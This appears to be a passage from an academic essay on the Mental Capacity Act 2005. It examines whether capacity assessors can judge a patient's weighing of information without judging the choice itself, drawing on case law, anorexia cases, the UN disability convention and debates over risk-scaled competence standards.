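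He also set a realistic standard of understanding. JB needed the broad, general grasp of the operation and its risks that is expected of the population at large, and the judge thought it wrong to expect more of a patient whose capacity is in doubt. He did not want anyone to confuse incapacity with avoidance or indecision, which are common responses to a horrible choice.

An independent psychiatrist and a surgeon both found that JB could decide. The surgeon thought that amputation below the knee was the only sensible clinical decision, but that JB was free to reject it. According to IBTimes UK's *West Midlands Woman Whose Foot 'Fell Off' Wins Right to Keep Her Gangrenous Leg*, Jackson ruled that her doctors had to respect her decision.

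Both English judges were following a line of cases that began before the Act. In Re C (1994), a patient with schizophrenia in a secure hospital refused an amputation. He had the delusion that he had had an international career in medicine, but the judge upheld his refusal because he was satisfied that the patient understood the treatment information and believed it in his own way.

### The pull towards protection

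The wish to protect someone, like risk to life, can tempt a court to judge the choice. In CC v KK (2012), an elderly woman with dementia disagreed with professionals about where she should live and what care she should have. Mr Justice Baker found that she had capacity, despite expert evidence to the contrary. Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues (2019) report in *Taking capacity seriously* that he warned professionals and the court against the "protection imperative", the perceived need to protect a vulnerable adult. A year earlier, in PH v A Local Authority, he had said that everyone involved, including the judge, may feel drawn towards the more protective outcome and so fail to assess capacity objectively.

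Baker also held that a person need weigh only the salient details of a decision, and that different people may give them different weight. Assessors must not start from a "blank canvas" and have to present detailed options before they can fairly judge whether the person can weigh them. For example, a social worker might ask a woman where she wants to live, and she might say "home". If nobody has told her how many visits a carer could make or what would happen if she fell at night, her failure to discuss these things shows nothing about her ability to weigh them. The assessor then has little evidence except her preference for the riskier option.

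A loose link between the impairment and the decision has a similar effect. In PC v City of York Council (2013), the Court of Appeal overturned a finding that a married woman with mild learning difficulties lacked capacity to decide whether to live with her husband when he came out of prison. The first judge had described her inability as "referable to" or "significantly" related to her impairment, but the Act requires the impairment to cause the inability. Lord Justice McFarlane feared that an assessor who begins with the diagnosis will weaken this causal link. Many vulnerable people have some impairment, and if that were enough, professionals alarmed by a person's choice could easily find that the person lacked capacity.

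The judge in Re C divided a patient's decision into three stages, the second of which was believing the treatment information. Parliament did not include belief in the Act's test, so an assessor who relies on a person's disbelief has to explain how it prevents them from understanding or weighing the information.

The most prominent recent dispute over the rule, Thirumalesh, concerned a 19-year-old woman with a rare mitochondrial disease. She did not accept her doctors' view that she was dying, and wanted to travel abroad for experimental treatment. Two psychiatrists thought she had capacity, but in 2023 a judge in the Court of Protection found that she lacked it, largely because she did not believe her doctors' prognosis. The Court of Appeal overturned that finding in 2024, after her death.

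Her case differs from that of a patient who denies having a tumour that is visible on a scan. A prognosis is a prediction, and someone who hopes to beat it may understand it fully. Her disbelief may still be a symptom, for example if she thought her doctors were impostors, but showing this requires evidence of how she came to disbelieve them.

### Whether the choice can count as evidence

MacDonald stated a stricter rule than the Act's wording requires when he wrote that the outcome of a decision "is not relevant" to whether the person has capacity. Mr Justice Bell said much the same in 2018 in the Supreme Court of Victoria, Australia. Boyle, in *Is the Wisdom of a Person's Decision Relevant to Their Capacity*, argues that both judges misstated the law. The authorities they cited forbid a court to decide capacity by the outcome, but do not forbid it to consider the outcome along with other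 evidence.

Boyle also points to older decisions of the English Court of Appeal. In Re T (1992), Lord Donaldson said that a choice contrary to what most adults would make is relevant only if there are other reasons to doubt the person's capacity, in which case it may "tip the balance". In Re MB (1997), Lady Justice Butler-Sloss held that irrationality is not the same as incompetence but may be evidence of it. No court has overruled either decision.

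Boyle's reading fits the word "merely" better than MacDonald's does, but C could have lost under Lord Donaldson's wording. MacDonald called the evidence finely balanced, and two psychiatrists had given other reasons to doubt her capacity. If an unusual choice could decide the matter at that point, she would have lost because most people in her position would have accepted dialysis. MacDonald's rule prevents this and leaves close cases to the burden of proof, but it also requires assessors to ignore something that may have a little value as evidence.

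MacDonald did consider the content of C's choice. He compared it with the values she had held all her life, and the fit supported his finding that she had weighed the information. Boyle praises him for this and recommends that every assessor explore the person's values, attitudes and relationships before deciding. But a poor fit with someone's past values is weaker evidence of incapacity than a good fit is of capacity. People change their minds about what matters, particularly when they are seriously ill, and a rule that held them to their old values would be another outcome test.

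Boyle doubts that a statutory ban on considering outcomes would achieve much, because assessors would still form a view of the choice and merely leave it out of their written reasons. A later section examines his broader claim that nobody can judge how a person weighs information without some view of the choice. He also worries that some courts rely too heavily on medical evidence, citing Re Bridges, a Queensland case about a refusal of dialysis.

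### Forty disputes

Ruck Keene and colleagues collected 381 published judgments of the Court of Protection and 22 appeals from the court's first ten years, October 2007 to October 2017. They found 40 cases in which the parties disputed a person's current capacity and the judge settled the matter. The judge found that the person had capacity in 13 cases and lacked it in 22. In the other five, the judge found that the person could make some of the decisions at issue but not others.

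Independent experts gave evidence in 35 of the 40 cases, and in 15 of those (43%) they disagreed with each other or with the professionals caring for the person. Even people with specialist training often reached opposite conclusions about the same person under the same statute. The 43% rate can't be applied to all assessments, because the researchers chose only cases that were in dispute.

In the other 20 cases there was no such disagreement. The judge accepted the expert view in 16 and rejected it in 4, and in all 4 rejections the judge found that the person had capacity. If judges were more protective than experts, some of those four should have been findings of incapacity. But four cases are very few, and in Thirumalesh, which falls outside the period, the judge departed from the experts to find incapacity. The 16 cases of agreement are weak evidence either way, since a judge who follows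 an expert also repeats any mistake the expert made by judging the choice.

In three of those four cases the judge had heard directly from the person. One was WBC v Z (2016), about a young woman with a learning disability and autism. An expert had taken some of her answers as signs of incapacity, but Mr Justice Cobb thought they could just as easily show naivety, immaturity or embarrassment. Among all the cases in the sample with a clear result, judges found capacity in 6 of the 12 in which they had spoken to the person and in 7 of the 23 in which they had not. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), and judges may be more likely to meet people who are more able.

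In 23 of the study's cases, the judge found incapacity on at least one issue and named an inability. Judges named inability to use or weigh information in 21 of these cases, and in 7 it was the only inability they named. Those seven people included one with an eating disorder, two with brain injuries and two with psychosis. Judges named inability to understand in 15 cases, but on its own in only 2, and they never named inability to retain information on its own. Disputes in court therefore mostly concern weighing, the part of the test that leaves most room for the assessor's own values.

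Judges did not always apply the rest of the Act fully. They considered whether anyone had taken practical steps to help the person decide in only 23 of the 40 cases. They considered causation more often after the Court of Appeal's 2013 ruling in the York case. Before 2013 they considered whether the impairment caused the inability to decide in 4 of 15 cases, and from 2013 onwards in 17 of 25.

Ruck Keene and colleagues also discuss earlier research by Paula Case on how judges handle conflicting medical evidence. Judges who rejected an expert's view tended to give an ordinary explanation for behaviour the expert had treated as a symptom. In some cases where the experts disagreed and the judge found incapacity, the judge relied on the majority expert opinion, or on the longest or most recent assessment, without relating it to the abilities in the Act. A judge who decides this way may not be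 judging whether the person's choice was wise, but cannot tell whether the experts did.

High Court judges heard 28 of the 37 cases that came directly from the Court of Protection, but district judges hear most health and welfare disputes and seldom publish their judgments. The researchers crudely estimate that the 381 judgments they searched are about a third of one per cent of those the court might have produced in the period.

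## Whether a person's weighing can be judged without judging the choice

When judges find that someone lacks capacity under the English test, they rely on the part about weighing information more often than on any other. Some philosophers argue that judging how a person weighs information requires some view of the choice. If they are right, an assessor who would never call a refusal unwise may still overrule it because it seems unwise, by finding that the patient cannot weigh the information.

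Hass (2022), in *Reasoning and reversibility in capacity law*, describes a key objective of the law as letting clinicians and judges avoid value judgements about patients' reasons for refusing treatment. The argument from weighing is that they cannot avoid them. Banner (2012), in *Unreasonable reasons*, gives a version of it that runs roughly as follows:

1. A person has capacity only if they can use or weigh the relevant information.
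2. An assessor cannot watch someone weigh. They hear what the person says and see what the person chooses. If they conclude that the weighing has gone wrong, they mean that some piece of information had too much influence on the choice, or too little.
3. "Too much" and "too little" presuppose a standard for how much influence the information should have had.
4. The facts do not contain this standard. It is a fact that an operation kills 8% of patients, but how much that should matter depends on what is worth living for and what is worth avoiding.
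5. The Act does not contain it either, so the assessor has to supply it, and the assessor's values come with it.

Banner illustrates the argument with a man at traffic lights who is told that a lorry is speeding along the road and ignoring the red lights. He understands, and steps out in front of it. An onlooker would say that he had failed to use the information, but Banner acknowledges that this assumes he wanted to stay alive. If he wanted to die, he did use it. In either case, the onlooker knows nothing about his reasoning and judges it by assuming what he valued.

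The argument is weaker when the person has made a mistake of fact. In a 1996 case, a woman refused an emergency caesarean because she denied that she was pregnant. In a 2006 case, another refused a hysterectomy because she wanted children and believed that she had none, although she had two grown children. An assessor can recognize these mistakes without taking any view on the value of children. Banner warns against turning such cases into a rule that patients must believe their doctors, because medical evidence changes and beliefs about what a treatment can do vary considerably. Still, the argument has its full force only when patient and assessor agree on the facts but disagree about how much they matter.

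An assessor may need to rely on some values to judge how a person weighs a decision, but that doesn't mean judging the decision itself. When a woman of 80 refuses bowel surgery, her assessor has to recognise that a person might want to avoid months of hospital treatment, but doesn't have to agree that avoiding it is worth an earlier death. Banner defends a weak standard of this kind, which requires reasonable relations between what patients hear, what they believe and value, and what they decide. Many different decisions can meet that standard, and she doesn't think anyone can reduce these relations to a list of criteria. It is harder to say whether such a weak standard gives any answer when the patient's values are themselves in doubt.

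### A woman who understands everything and refuses food

Consider a woman of 30 who has had anorexia since she was 14. She weighs so little that she may soon die, and her doctors want to feed her through a tube in her nose. She can explain what the tube does and why they recommend it. She agrees that she will probably die without it, and she doesn't want to die. She refuses because being thin and in control of what she eats matters more to her than anything else, including staying alive.

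Charles Culver, a psychiatrist, and Bernard Gert, a philosopher, describe a patient much like the woman of 30. According to Banner, they would be reluctant to accept that this patient had capacity, although she seems to meet every criterion. The woman of 30 understands and retains the information and communicates her decision, so only her weighing is in doubt. Her reasons are also realistic. Banner reports that researchers studying how people with anorexia make decisions found that a patient may refuse treatment without wishing to die, because death and disability matter less to her than the anorexia does.

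English judges have faced the same problem in cases of severe anorexia. *Conceptual and Ethical Problems in the Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2015) discusses two women whose cases reached the Court of Protection in 2012. Ms L, who was 29, weighed almost three stone (about 19 kg), and her doctors expected her to die within weeks whatever anyone did. Ms E, who was 32, also depended on alcohol and opiates. Mr Justice Peter Jackson found that Ms E lacked capacity because her need to avoid gaining weight overpowered every other thought.

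MacDonald's ruling in the dialysis case supports the opposite view, because it lets patients give a piece of information no weight. Under that rule the woman of 30 is free to rank thinness above survival, whereas under Jackson's reasoning her illness determines the ranking and she has no control over it. Her words and actions would be the same under either description.

An assessor cannot show that a woman with anorexia is unable to weigh her options just by pointing out that one consideration decides everything for her. A lifelong Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood also lets one consideration outweigh all others, and the law accepts her refusal. A mother who would not sell her child at any price does the same, and nobody thinks she has failed to weigh the money. People can treat something as decisive because they have weighed it. A defender of the process test therefore has to explain how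 the woman with anorexia differs from the Witness, or accept that the law should treat them alike.

### Judging her by her own values

The assessor could apply the patient's values instead of their own. They would find out what the patient has believed and valued, whatever those beliefs and values are, and ask whether the decision reasonably follows from them. Banner traces this view to a 1997 commentary by the legal scholar Ian Kennedy. MacDonald did something similar when he compared C's refusal with the "sparkly" life she had always wanted.

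The method works well when an illness is recent. If a cautious man with a high fever insists on walking home through the snow, his family can say that this is unlike him. But the woman of 30 has been ill for more than half her life and has no adult values from before the illness. Using the values she had at 13 would mean holding her to a child's opinions, which nobody would do to a healthy adult. If the assessor uses the values she has now, her refusal follows from them and she passes.

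A patient's clear reasoning may count against her. Banner describes a 1995 Court of Appeal case about a chronically depressed woman with borderline personality disorder whose refusal to eat had put her life in danger. She explained her reasons rigorously. The judge said her "very self-awareness and acute self-analysis" led him to doubt that she had made a true choice. The court allowed doctors to feed her by tube under the Mental Health Act. Banner concludes that in practice, when doctors suspect an impairment, a coherent and consistent reasoning process is not enough to establish capacity.

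Freyenhagen and O'Shea argue in *Hidden Substance* that this difficulty is general. They call an account of capacity normatively neutral if it presupposes only values that the assessed person does or would accept. In their view, an assessor who follows such an account will judge some people to have capacity when they don't, particularly people with depression, anorexia or schizophrenia, because these disorders can damage the ability to value things. They consider two ways of repairing a neutral account and reject both.

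One repair is to treat everyone with a mental disorder as lacking capacity. That would cover the woman with anorexia, but it is a status test, because it makes capacity depend on diagnosis. It would also have taken the decision away from the patient in Re C, who had schizophrenia and whose refusal of an amputation the judge upheld.

The other repair is to add a requirement that favours no particular values. The choice might have to be consistent, express the person's identity, be one they do not feel alienated from on reflection, or be free of compulsion. The woman of 30 could meet the first three requirements. Her refusal is consistent, she regards the anorexia as part of who she is, and she becomes surer the more she reflects. The requirement to be free of compulsion is more promising, and the Law Commission had compulsion in mind when it explained why people must be able to weigh information.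 But the assessor then has to tell a compulsion from a deep commitment. The woman may say she cannot bring herself to accept the tube, and the Witness may say the same about blood.

A conflict within the patient's own values can still be evidence. Banner notes that people with anorexia can often see why a dangerously underweight person has to be fed by force. Suppose the woman of 30 agrees that doctors should feed another patient of her age and weight, but cannot say how her own case differs. Her refusal then fails by a standard she accepts, without the assessor having to supply one. This is useful evidence but not proof, because healthy people often make exceptions of themselves, as smokers do when they tell their children not to smoke. Looking for such conflicts also doesn't help with a patient who thinks that nobody should be fed against their will.

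### Asking only whether she can weigh at all

Under the Act, an assessor must establish that a person is unable to weigh information, not merely that they weighed it badly. Someone who is able to weigh information may still do it badly, just as a good driver may crash. If assessors looked only for the ability, they might not need to judge how much weight anything deserves.

The philosopher Tim Thornton argues that people can weigh information if they usually reach the decision that the information supports. Herissone-Kelly (2010) summarises his argument in *Capacity and Consent in England and Wales*. Following Wittgenstein, Thornton rejects the natural alternative, which is that capacity consists in a correct process, carried out by a mechanism in the mind that exists apart from the decisions it produces. He objects that nobody is ever conscious of such a mechanism and that supposing it exists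 explains nothing. Someone who can weigh information in Thornton's sense can still get any single decision wrong, so his account is compatible with the unwise-decision rule.

Thornton's account explains how a capable person can choose unwisely, but it does not keep out the assessor's values, because somebody has to say which decisions are generally right. It also fits awkwardly with the rule that capacity concerns one decision at one time. The woman of 30 may hold down a job, manage her mortgage and make sensible decisions about antibiotics. If all her decisions count, she has the general ability and passes. If only her decisions about food count, she has made the wrong ones for 16 years and fails, but only because the assessor has judged her choices. Herissone-Kelly leaves open whether an ability that is only partly independent of its results is enough for the Act's purposes.

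A more practical way to test whether someone can weigh the facts is to change them and see whether the answer changes. An assessor might ask the woman whether she would accept the tube for two weeks, or if it only kept her weight steady, or if it would keep her alive for her sister's wedding. If her answers vary in ways that make sense, she is weighing the facts, even if her decision seems odd. If her answer never changes, that is some evidence that she can't weigh them. Either way, the assessor doesn't have to decide which answer is right.

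But nothing would persuade the Witness to accept blood either. The Act distinguishes the two women because an impairment must cause the inability, and the Witness has no impairment. The diagnosis therefore separates the two cases, which the weighing test was supposed to do. Relying on the diagnosis is reasonable when doctors can establish the impairment separately from the choice. For instance, they can diagnose dementia from a patient's memory and then ask whether it explains her refusal of surgery.

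With anorexia the two are harder to separate, because overriding values of this kind are, in Banner's words, "intrinsic to the eating disorder diagnosis". The same preference is then treated both as evidence of the impairment and as the inability that the impairment is meant to cause. Banner insists that clinicians must identify an impairment before assessing capacity, not through the assessment, since otherwise they could deny capacity to anyone whose values they consider unusual or harmful. The reasoning is not circular if the refusal depends on some other feature of the illness. The assessor could rely on a plain mistake of fact if the woman of 30 refused the tube because she believed that she was fat, but she knows exactly how thin she is.

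### Admitting that the choice counts

Some writers accept the argument from weighing and conclude that assessors should openly consider what a person chooses. Culver and Gert's other patient shows why this view is appealing. She has chronic depression and needs an operation to remove an ovarian tumour. She understands that she is likely to die without it and can discuss the options, but the decision has no emotional significance for her. She will not consent because she is ambivalent about whether she lives or dies. Her understanding and logic are sound, but her indifference seems wrong.

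In Gert's general theory of rationality, it is irrational to bring serious harm on oneself without an adequate reason. Someone who judged the depressed woman by this theory could say directly that she is accepting death for nothing. Pickering, Newton-Howes and Young likewise argue that the harmfulness of a choice should count when someone judges competence. (Whether a dangerous choice should also require more ability, or stronger proof of ability, is a separate dispute.)

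The best argument for this position is that it is candid. According to the Explanatory Notes, an assessor's preconceptions must play no part in the assessment. *Conceptual and Ethical Problems in the Mental Capacity Act 2005* identifies what looks like a double bind, because the Act itself depends on preconceptions, beginning with the idea that actions divide into those done with capacity and those done without it. The article recommends that everyone be open about which preconceptions assessors may use. Freyenhagen argues in *Autonomy's Substance* that, at least in liberal societies, an account of autonomy should be judged by whether reasonable people can accept the values built into it, not by whether it is free of values. An assessor might write that the woman of 30 lacks capacity because no reasonable person would rank thinness above life. Her lawyer could challenge that statement more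 easily than a report stating only that she "could not weigh the information".

Parliament considered a version of this approach and rejected it. Coggon and Kong recount that, during the debates on the Mental Capacity Bill, Lord Brennan proposed that a decision should be invalid if the doctor responsible for the treatment, or another decision-maker such as a court, considered it "wholly irrational". He also proposed invalidating decisions that went against the public interest in preserving life or preventing suicide. Ministers took a thinner view of autonomy, in which it matters that people decide for themselves, whatever the quality of the decision. Baroness Ashton, a minister, invited any member of the House of Lords who had never made an unwise decision to stand up.

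Under Lord Brennan's amendment, the doctor whose advice a patient had rejected could have ruled that the rejection was irrational. Replacing the doctor's opinion with that of reasonable people would remove this conflict of interest, but the Jehovah's Witness could still be overruled, because most people think that life matters more than either thinness or a doctrine about blood. To protect her and overrule the woman with anorexia, an assessor needs a reason to respect religious values but not anorexic ones. Banner doubts that any evaluative standard could separate them. Hass, in *Reasonableness in Capacity Law*, finds a similar gap in how judges treat bizarre beliefs, because the law has no standard for deciding when a belief is unreasonable enough to be evidence of incapacity.

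The standard cannot be how many people share a value, because a solitary believer would then have less right to refuse than a member of a large church. Such a standard would have the effect MacDonald warned against in the extract from C's case published by 39 Essex Chambers, "penalising individuality and demanding conformity".

### Abandoning the test

If assessors can't apply the test without relying on their own values, perhaps the law should stop using it to take decisions away from people. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities reached that conclusion in General Comment No. 1 (2014), which interprets Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities. Under Article 12, disabled people enjoy legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". Legal capacity is the standing to hold and exercise rights, for example by signing a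 contract or refusing an operation. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person who cannot decide can lose the power to exercise those rights.

The Committee objected that states apply the functional test in a way that discriminates against disabled people, and that assessors who use it claim to know the inner workings of another person's mind. It wanted states to replace best-interests decisions with support for people to make their own. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, it said, others should act on the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences. Bartlett, in *Re-thinking the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, describes the Committee as questioning whether capacity should be a legal structure at all.

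The UK ratified the Convention in 2009. The Essex Autonomy Project then examined whether the Act complied with it and reported to the Ministry of Justice. In *Achieving CRPD Compliance*, Martin, Michalowski and colleagues (2014) concluded that the functional test complies and that the Committee was wrong to demand an end to best-interests decisions.

Martin and colleagues start from a distinction in discrimination law. An employer who advertises a job only for men discriminates directly. An employer who accepts only applicants at least six feet tall excludes more women than men, which is unlawful if height has nothing to do with the job but may be lawful if the work requires it. The Convention contains no guidance on when such a requirement is acceptable. Martin and colleagues think it would be absurd to read it as banning all such requirements, since the bar exam disproportionately excludes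 people with learning disabilities and the firefighters' test people with mobility disabilities. A state can defend a test of decision-making ability in the same way, provided everyone faces the same test and the ability really matters.

They did find that two other parts of the Act breach the Convention. The requirement that an impairment cause the inability singles out people with certain disabilities, so they would delete it. They would also have decision-makers follow a person's wishes, if these can reasonably be found out, unless there is a good enough reason to override them.

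This defence works better against the charge of discrimination than against the argument from weighing. Anyone can check a height requirement with a tape measure, but two assessors with different values may disagree about whether the woman of 30 can weigh information. Deleting the impairment requirement would also expose more people to this problem. At present, a healthy man who invests everything he owns in a hopeless business keeps his legal capacity however badly he weighs the risks, because he has no impairment. The Law Commission supported the requirement in 1995 because it expected many more people to fail a functional test without it.

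Abolishing the test would not necessarily remove the evaluative judgement. Supporters could spend weeks helping the woman of 30 to think about treatment, and might persuade her. If they don't, they can accept her refusal and let her die, or they can point out that she also wants to live and conclude that this is what she really wants. To reach that conclusion, they must decide which of her two wishes represents her will, which requires a view about which matters more. They would then be making an evaluative judgement without a test or a burden of proof to restrain them.

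### Consent without capacity

In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that people who fail the process test can still give legally effective consent for the purposes of Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to liberty. Broadly, a state deprives a person of liberty under Article 5 if it confines them without their valid consent. It must then follow a procedure set out in law and give them access to a court.

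The issue arises because many people who cannot decide where to live do not object to where they are. Herissone-Kelly describes HL, a severely autistic man. Bournewood Hospital admitted him without formally detaining him because he did not resist. He never expressed a wish to leave, but staff would have stopped him if he had tried. The European Court of Human Rights found that confining him in this way violated his rights, and Parliament responded in 2007 with the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, a system for authorising and reviewing such confinement.

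In Cheshire West (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that a person is deprived of liberty if they are under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Lawyers took the ruling to mean that anyone who lacked capacity to decide where to live could not consent to being confined there. The Minister of Health in Northern Ireland wanted to issue guidance under which such a person could consent by expressing their wishes and feelings. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the Supreme Court whether the guidance would be lawful.

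In *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* and held that valid consent under Article 5 is not the same as capacity in domestic law. A person can give this consent if they have a basic awareness of their living arrangements, enough to know and communicate whether they are happy with them. The justices also held that consent should not be inferred where there is serious doubt.

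Suppose the 80-year-old woman moves some years later into a care home with a locked front door. Her dementia is severe enough that she cannot say what care she needs or where else she might live, so she lacks capacity to decide. But she knows that she lives there, and she tells visitors that she likes it. Under Cheshire West she would have been deprived of her liberty, but now she probably would not be, because her contentment can count as consent and because judges must consider all the circumstances, including how normal her life there is.

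The justices applied their approach to two of the people in Cheshire West. One, known as MEG, lived in a small NHS home, took tranquillising medication, had outbursts, and sometimes had to be physically restrained. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026), the justices found that she was happy enough there to have validly consented, noting that she had shown no wish to leave and that the purpose of her medication was not to stop her forming a view. The example shows that the threshold for valid consent is low and that much now depends on whoever interprets a resident's mood.

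The ruling does not change the test of capacity or the rules on best interests. 39 Essex Chambers explain that if someone lacks capacity under the Mental Capacity Act, nobody can infer consent from their behaviour, and others must still make a best-interests decision. A surgeon therefore could not operate on the woman in the care home because she seemed cheerful about it. The ruling does not help the woman of 30 either. If she is confined on a ward and objects, she will usually be deprived of her liberty. She would then be entitled to safeguards, but would still have no power to refuse the tube.

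The change affects how many people get those safeguards. There were 365,000 requests for authorisation in the previous year, against an original official estimate of 21,000, and 39 Essex Chambers expect a significant fall over time. People outside the system lose access to non-means-tested legal aid, a representative, and an independent assessment of their best interests.

For this one purpose the justices have avoided the argument about weighing, because an assessor can judge whether a resident is happy without deciding whether she gives the right weight to anything. The test is close to the least demanding of the five that Roth, Meisel and Lidz listed in 1977, which a patient passed by showing any preference, and it has the same main weakness. A resident may be content because she has never learned that she could live elsewhere, and because she is content, she loses the independent check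 that might have discovered this.

The justices' reading of European law is also open to question. As 39 Essex Chambers point out, the European cases on valid consent concern people who had lost their legal capacity altogether, generally because a court had appointed a guardian. Such a person might well be able to decide where to live, which helps explain why their consent could count. In the UK, an assessor has found the resident unable to make this very decision. Three charities, Mind, Mencap and the National Autistic Society, put this distinction to the Supreme Court without success. Wells (2026), in *The Discipline of Reasons*, goes further and says that the court arguably permitted a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee that nobody shall be detained except by the law of the land. The judgment cannot go to the European Court of Human Rights, because it did not decide any individual's case.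 A challenge would have to come from, or on behalf of, a particular resident, and the ruling most affects residents who have not complained.

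## Whether riskier choices should need more ability or more proof

Many people who reject the outcome test still think that a dangerous choice calls for a more able decision-maker. Nobody examines a confused man's reasoning when he picks one of two similar antibiotics, but if he asks his doctors to turn off the ventilator that keeps him alive, they will want to know how well he understands the choice. Under a risk-scaled standard, a more dangerous choice requires either more ability or stronger proof of ability. Most of the literature calls this a sliding scale.

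### Drane's three levels

Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin (2024), in *Risk and Capacity*, begin their history of the idea with the President's Commission, which thought in 1982 that assessors may require less ability, and look for it less closely, when little depends on a decision. James Drane, an American bioethicist, then sorted medical choices into three levels. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, summarise his scheme before attacking it:

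- Level one covers treatment that is safe and very beneficial and has few alternatives. The patient need only be aware of the situation and say yes.
- Level two covers treatment that is somewhat dangerous or may not work, and cases where the diagnosis is doubtful or there are alternatives, including no treatment. The patient must understand the risks and outcomes of each option and decide on that basis.
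- Level three covers dangerous choices that run "counter to both professional and public rationality". The patient must give reasons which show that they have thought through the medical issues and related them to their own values. The reasons need not be scientific or publicly accepted, but they cannot be "purely private or idiosyncratic".

A man with blood poisoning who accepts antibiotics is at level one and passes, but if he refuses them, he is at level three and has to explain himself. The man with the infected foot who told his doctors that his reasons were none of their business would fail, although the Mental Capacity Act protects him. Culver and Gert also noticed that the scale tests something different at level three. Up to level two, a patient needs more and more understanding, but at level three the patient needs acceptable reasons, which is closer to the "rational reasons" test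 of 1977 than to a requirement for more understanding.

The philosophers Buchanan and Brock (1986) gave the standard its fullest early defence in *Deciding for Others*. They held that an assessment of competence has to protect both the patient's self-determination and well-being. The assessor compares the expected consequences of the choice with those of the alternatives. If the choice is substantially better for the patient, minimal competence is enough, and if it is substantially worse, the patient needs the highest level. English judges took a similar view before the Act. In Re T (1992) Lord Donaldson said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required", and Lady Justice Butler-Sloss repeated this in Re MB.

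In *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, Berens and Kim (2022) reviewed 41 publications for or against the standard. Twenty-two supported requiring more ability for riskier choices, 12 supported requiring only stronger evidence, and 7 supported neither. The most common argument in favour, made in 17 publications, was that the standard fits how doctors, lawyers and ordinary people already judge competence. That argument is weak if, as the Law Commission suspected, people often apply outcome tests in everyday practice.

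In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of psychiatrists who work with patients in general hospitals, several psychiatrists raised the threshold for capacity as the risk rose. In one case, an assessor had found that a woman with anorexia and a swallowing disorder lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then clarified that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. Other things may have changed between the two assessments. But if she had doubted the original warning, she was partly right, and the high threshold had counted against her because staff had overestimated the risk.

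### Able to accept but not to refuse

Buchanan and Brock acknowledged the surprising consequence that, under their standard, a patient may be competent to accept a treatment and, at the same time, not competent to refuse it. They thought that if an otherwise healthy person needs a safe procedure to save their life, accepting it should require minimal competence and refusing it the highest level.

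The bioethicist Mark Wicclair objected in 1991 that this is odd, because a patient has to understand and compare the same two options whichever they choose. Culver and Gert illustrated the objection with an imagined case of a depressed doctor who wishes to die and refuses treatment for a condition that is disabling but not life-threatening. He understands the options as well as his own doctors do, so he passes at level two. Then his illness worsens until the treatment could save his life. If he accepts it, he only has to say yes. If he keeps refusing and his reasons strike others as merely private, he counts as incompetent, although nothing in his mind has changed.

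In another of their examples, two doctors examine a patient with puzzling symptoms. He refuses further tests because he is in no pain and would rather wait. The doctor who thinks he is in little danger finds him competent, and the doctor who fears something serious does not. They agree about what he has said and understood, and disagree only about what his symptoms mean. Culver and Gert conclude that Drane was no longer measuring a property of the patient.

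Wicclair also argued that the standard makes the rule against overriding competent patients meaningless. If doctors may call a patient incompetent partly because the choice is dangerous, they can obey the rule and still override every choice that worries them. Brock replied that this would be true only if danger alone were enough to find a patient incompetent, whereas he and Buchanan also required deficient understanding or reasoning. This answers the extreme form of the charge, but a doctor can still raise the required level until a particular patient falls below it.

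A low bar is also dangerous, though critics of the standard mention this less often. Wicclair warned that patients who agree with their doctors might pass regardless of their mental state. The depressed woman who consented to electroconvulsive therapy because she hoped it would kill her would pass at level one if her doctors classed the treatment as safe and beneficial.

Berens and Kim found 15 publications that answered the objection about accepting and refusing, in several incompatible ways. Buchanan and Brock accepted that the result was odd but thought it worth tolerating. Brock, writing alone, and the philosopher Ian Wilks treated accepting and refusing as separate decisions, because people reach them by different reasoning. This is partly persuasive, since a patient can accept treatment by trusting the doctor, which takes less thought than working out why the doctor is wrong. But a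 patient can also refuse on simple grounds, such as a fear of needles, and someone who can only do as they are told has not compared the options.

A more convincing answer is that a refusal gives doctors more reason to investigate the patient's capacity. Brudney and Siegler defend treating refusal and acceptance differently on this ground, and Govert den Hartogh adds that if the investigation shows the patient to be incompetent, the finding applies to both. His answer treats the choice as a reason to assess capacity, which the unwise-decision rule allows. It also gives up the claim that a person can be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Den Hartogh can still set a higher standard for dangerous decisions, but it must apply to both answers.

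Culver and Gert wanted to abandon the standard and say openly that doctors may sometimes overrule a competent patient. Their example is a severely depressed man who understands everything but refuses food, fluids and electroconvulsive therapy because he wants to die. If his mood lifted slightly and he agreed to treatment, nobody would question his competence, so his doctors could not honestly cite incompetence if his mood dropped and he refused again. They would be overruling him because he would die for no adequate reason. Buchanan and Brock replied that a power to overrule competent patients would lead to "an intolerable level of abuse", particularly against people with unusual values. Culver and Gert wanted to limit the power to cases of death or serious and permanent injury, and to count as adequate any reason that a significant group of competent people accept.

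Much of this disagreement is about what "competence" means. Berens and Kim classified nine publications as treating competence purely as a matter of abilities within the person, and none of them supported requiring more ability as risk rises. Of 17 that let outside factors count, 16 supported it. If competence is an ability, a worsening illness cannot change it merely by making the choice riskier. It can if competence is a judgment about who should decide, but then the law needs another word for the ability.

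### More ability or more proof

The two versions of the risk-scaled standard are easy to confuse, so suppose a test could score decision-making ability from 0 to 100. Under the ability version, a patient might need 40 to choose an antibiotic and 80 to refuse dialysis. Under the proof version, the patient needs 60 for either choice, but the assessor has to be more certain that a patient refusing dialysis has reached 60. If everyone knows that a woman scores 65, she may refuse dialysis under the proof version but not under the ability version.

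The proof version avoids the oddest result because, if the facts about a patient are clear, the patient has the same ability whether accepting or refusing. Wicclair, who had criticised the ability version, thought that assessors could ask for stronger evidence when more is at stake. All 12 publications that support only the proof version appeared in 1990 or later, after the criticism had begun, and Berens and Kim found no publications that criticised the proof version.

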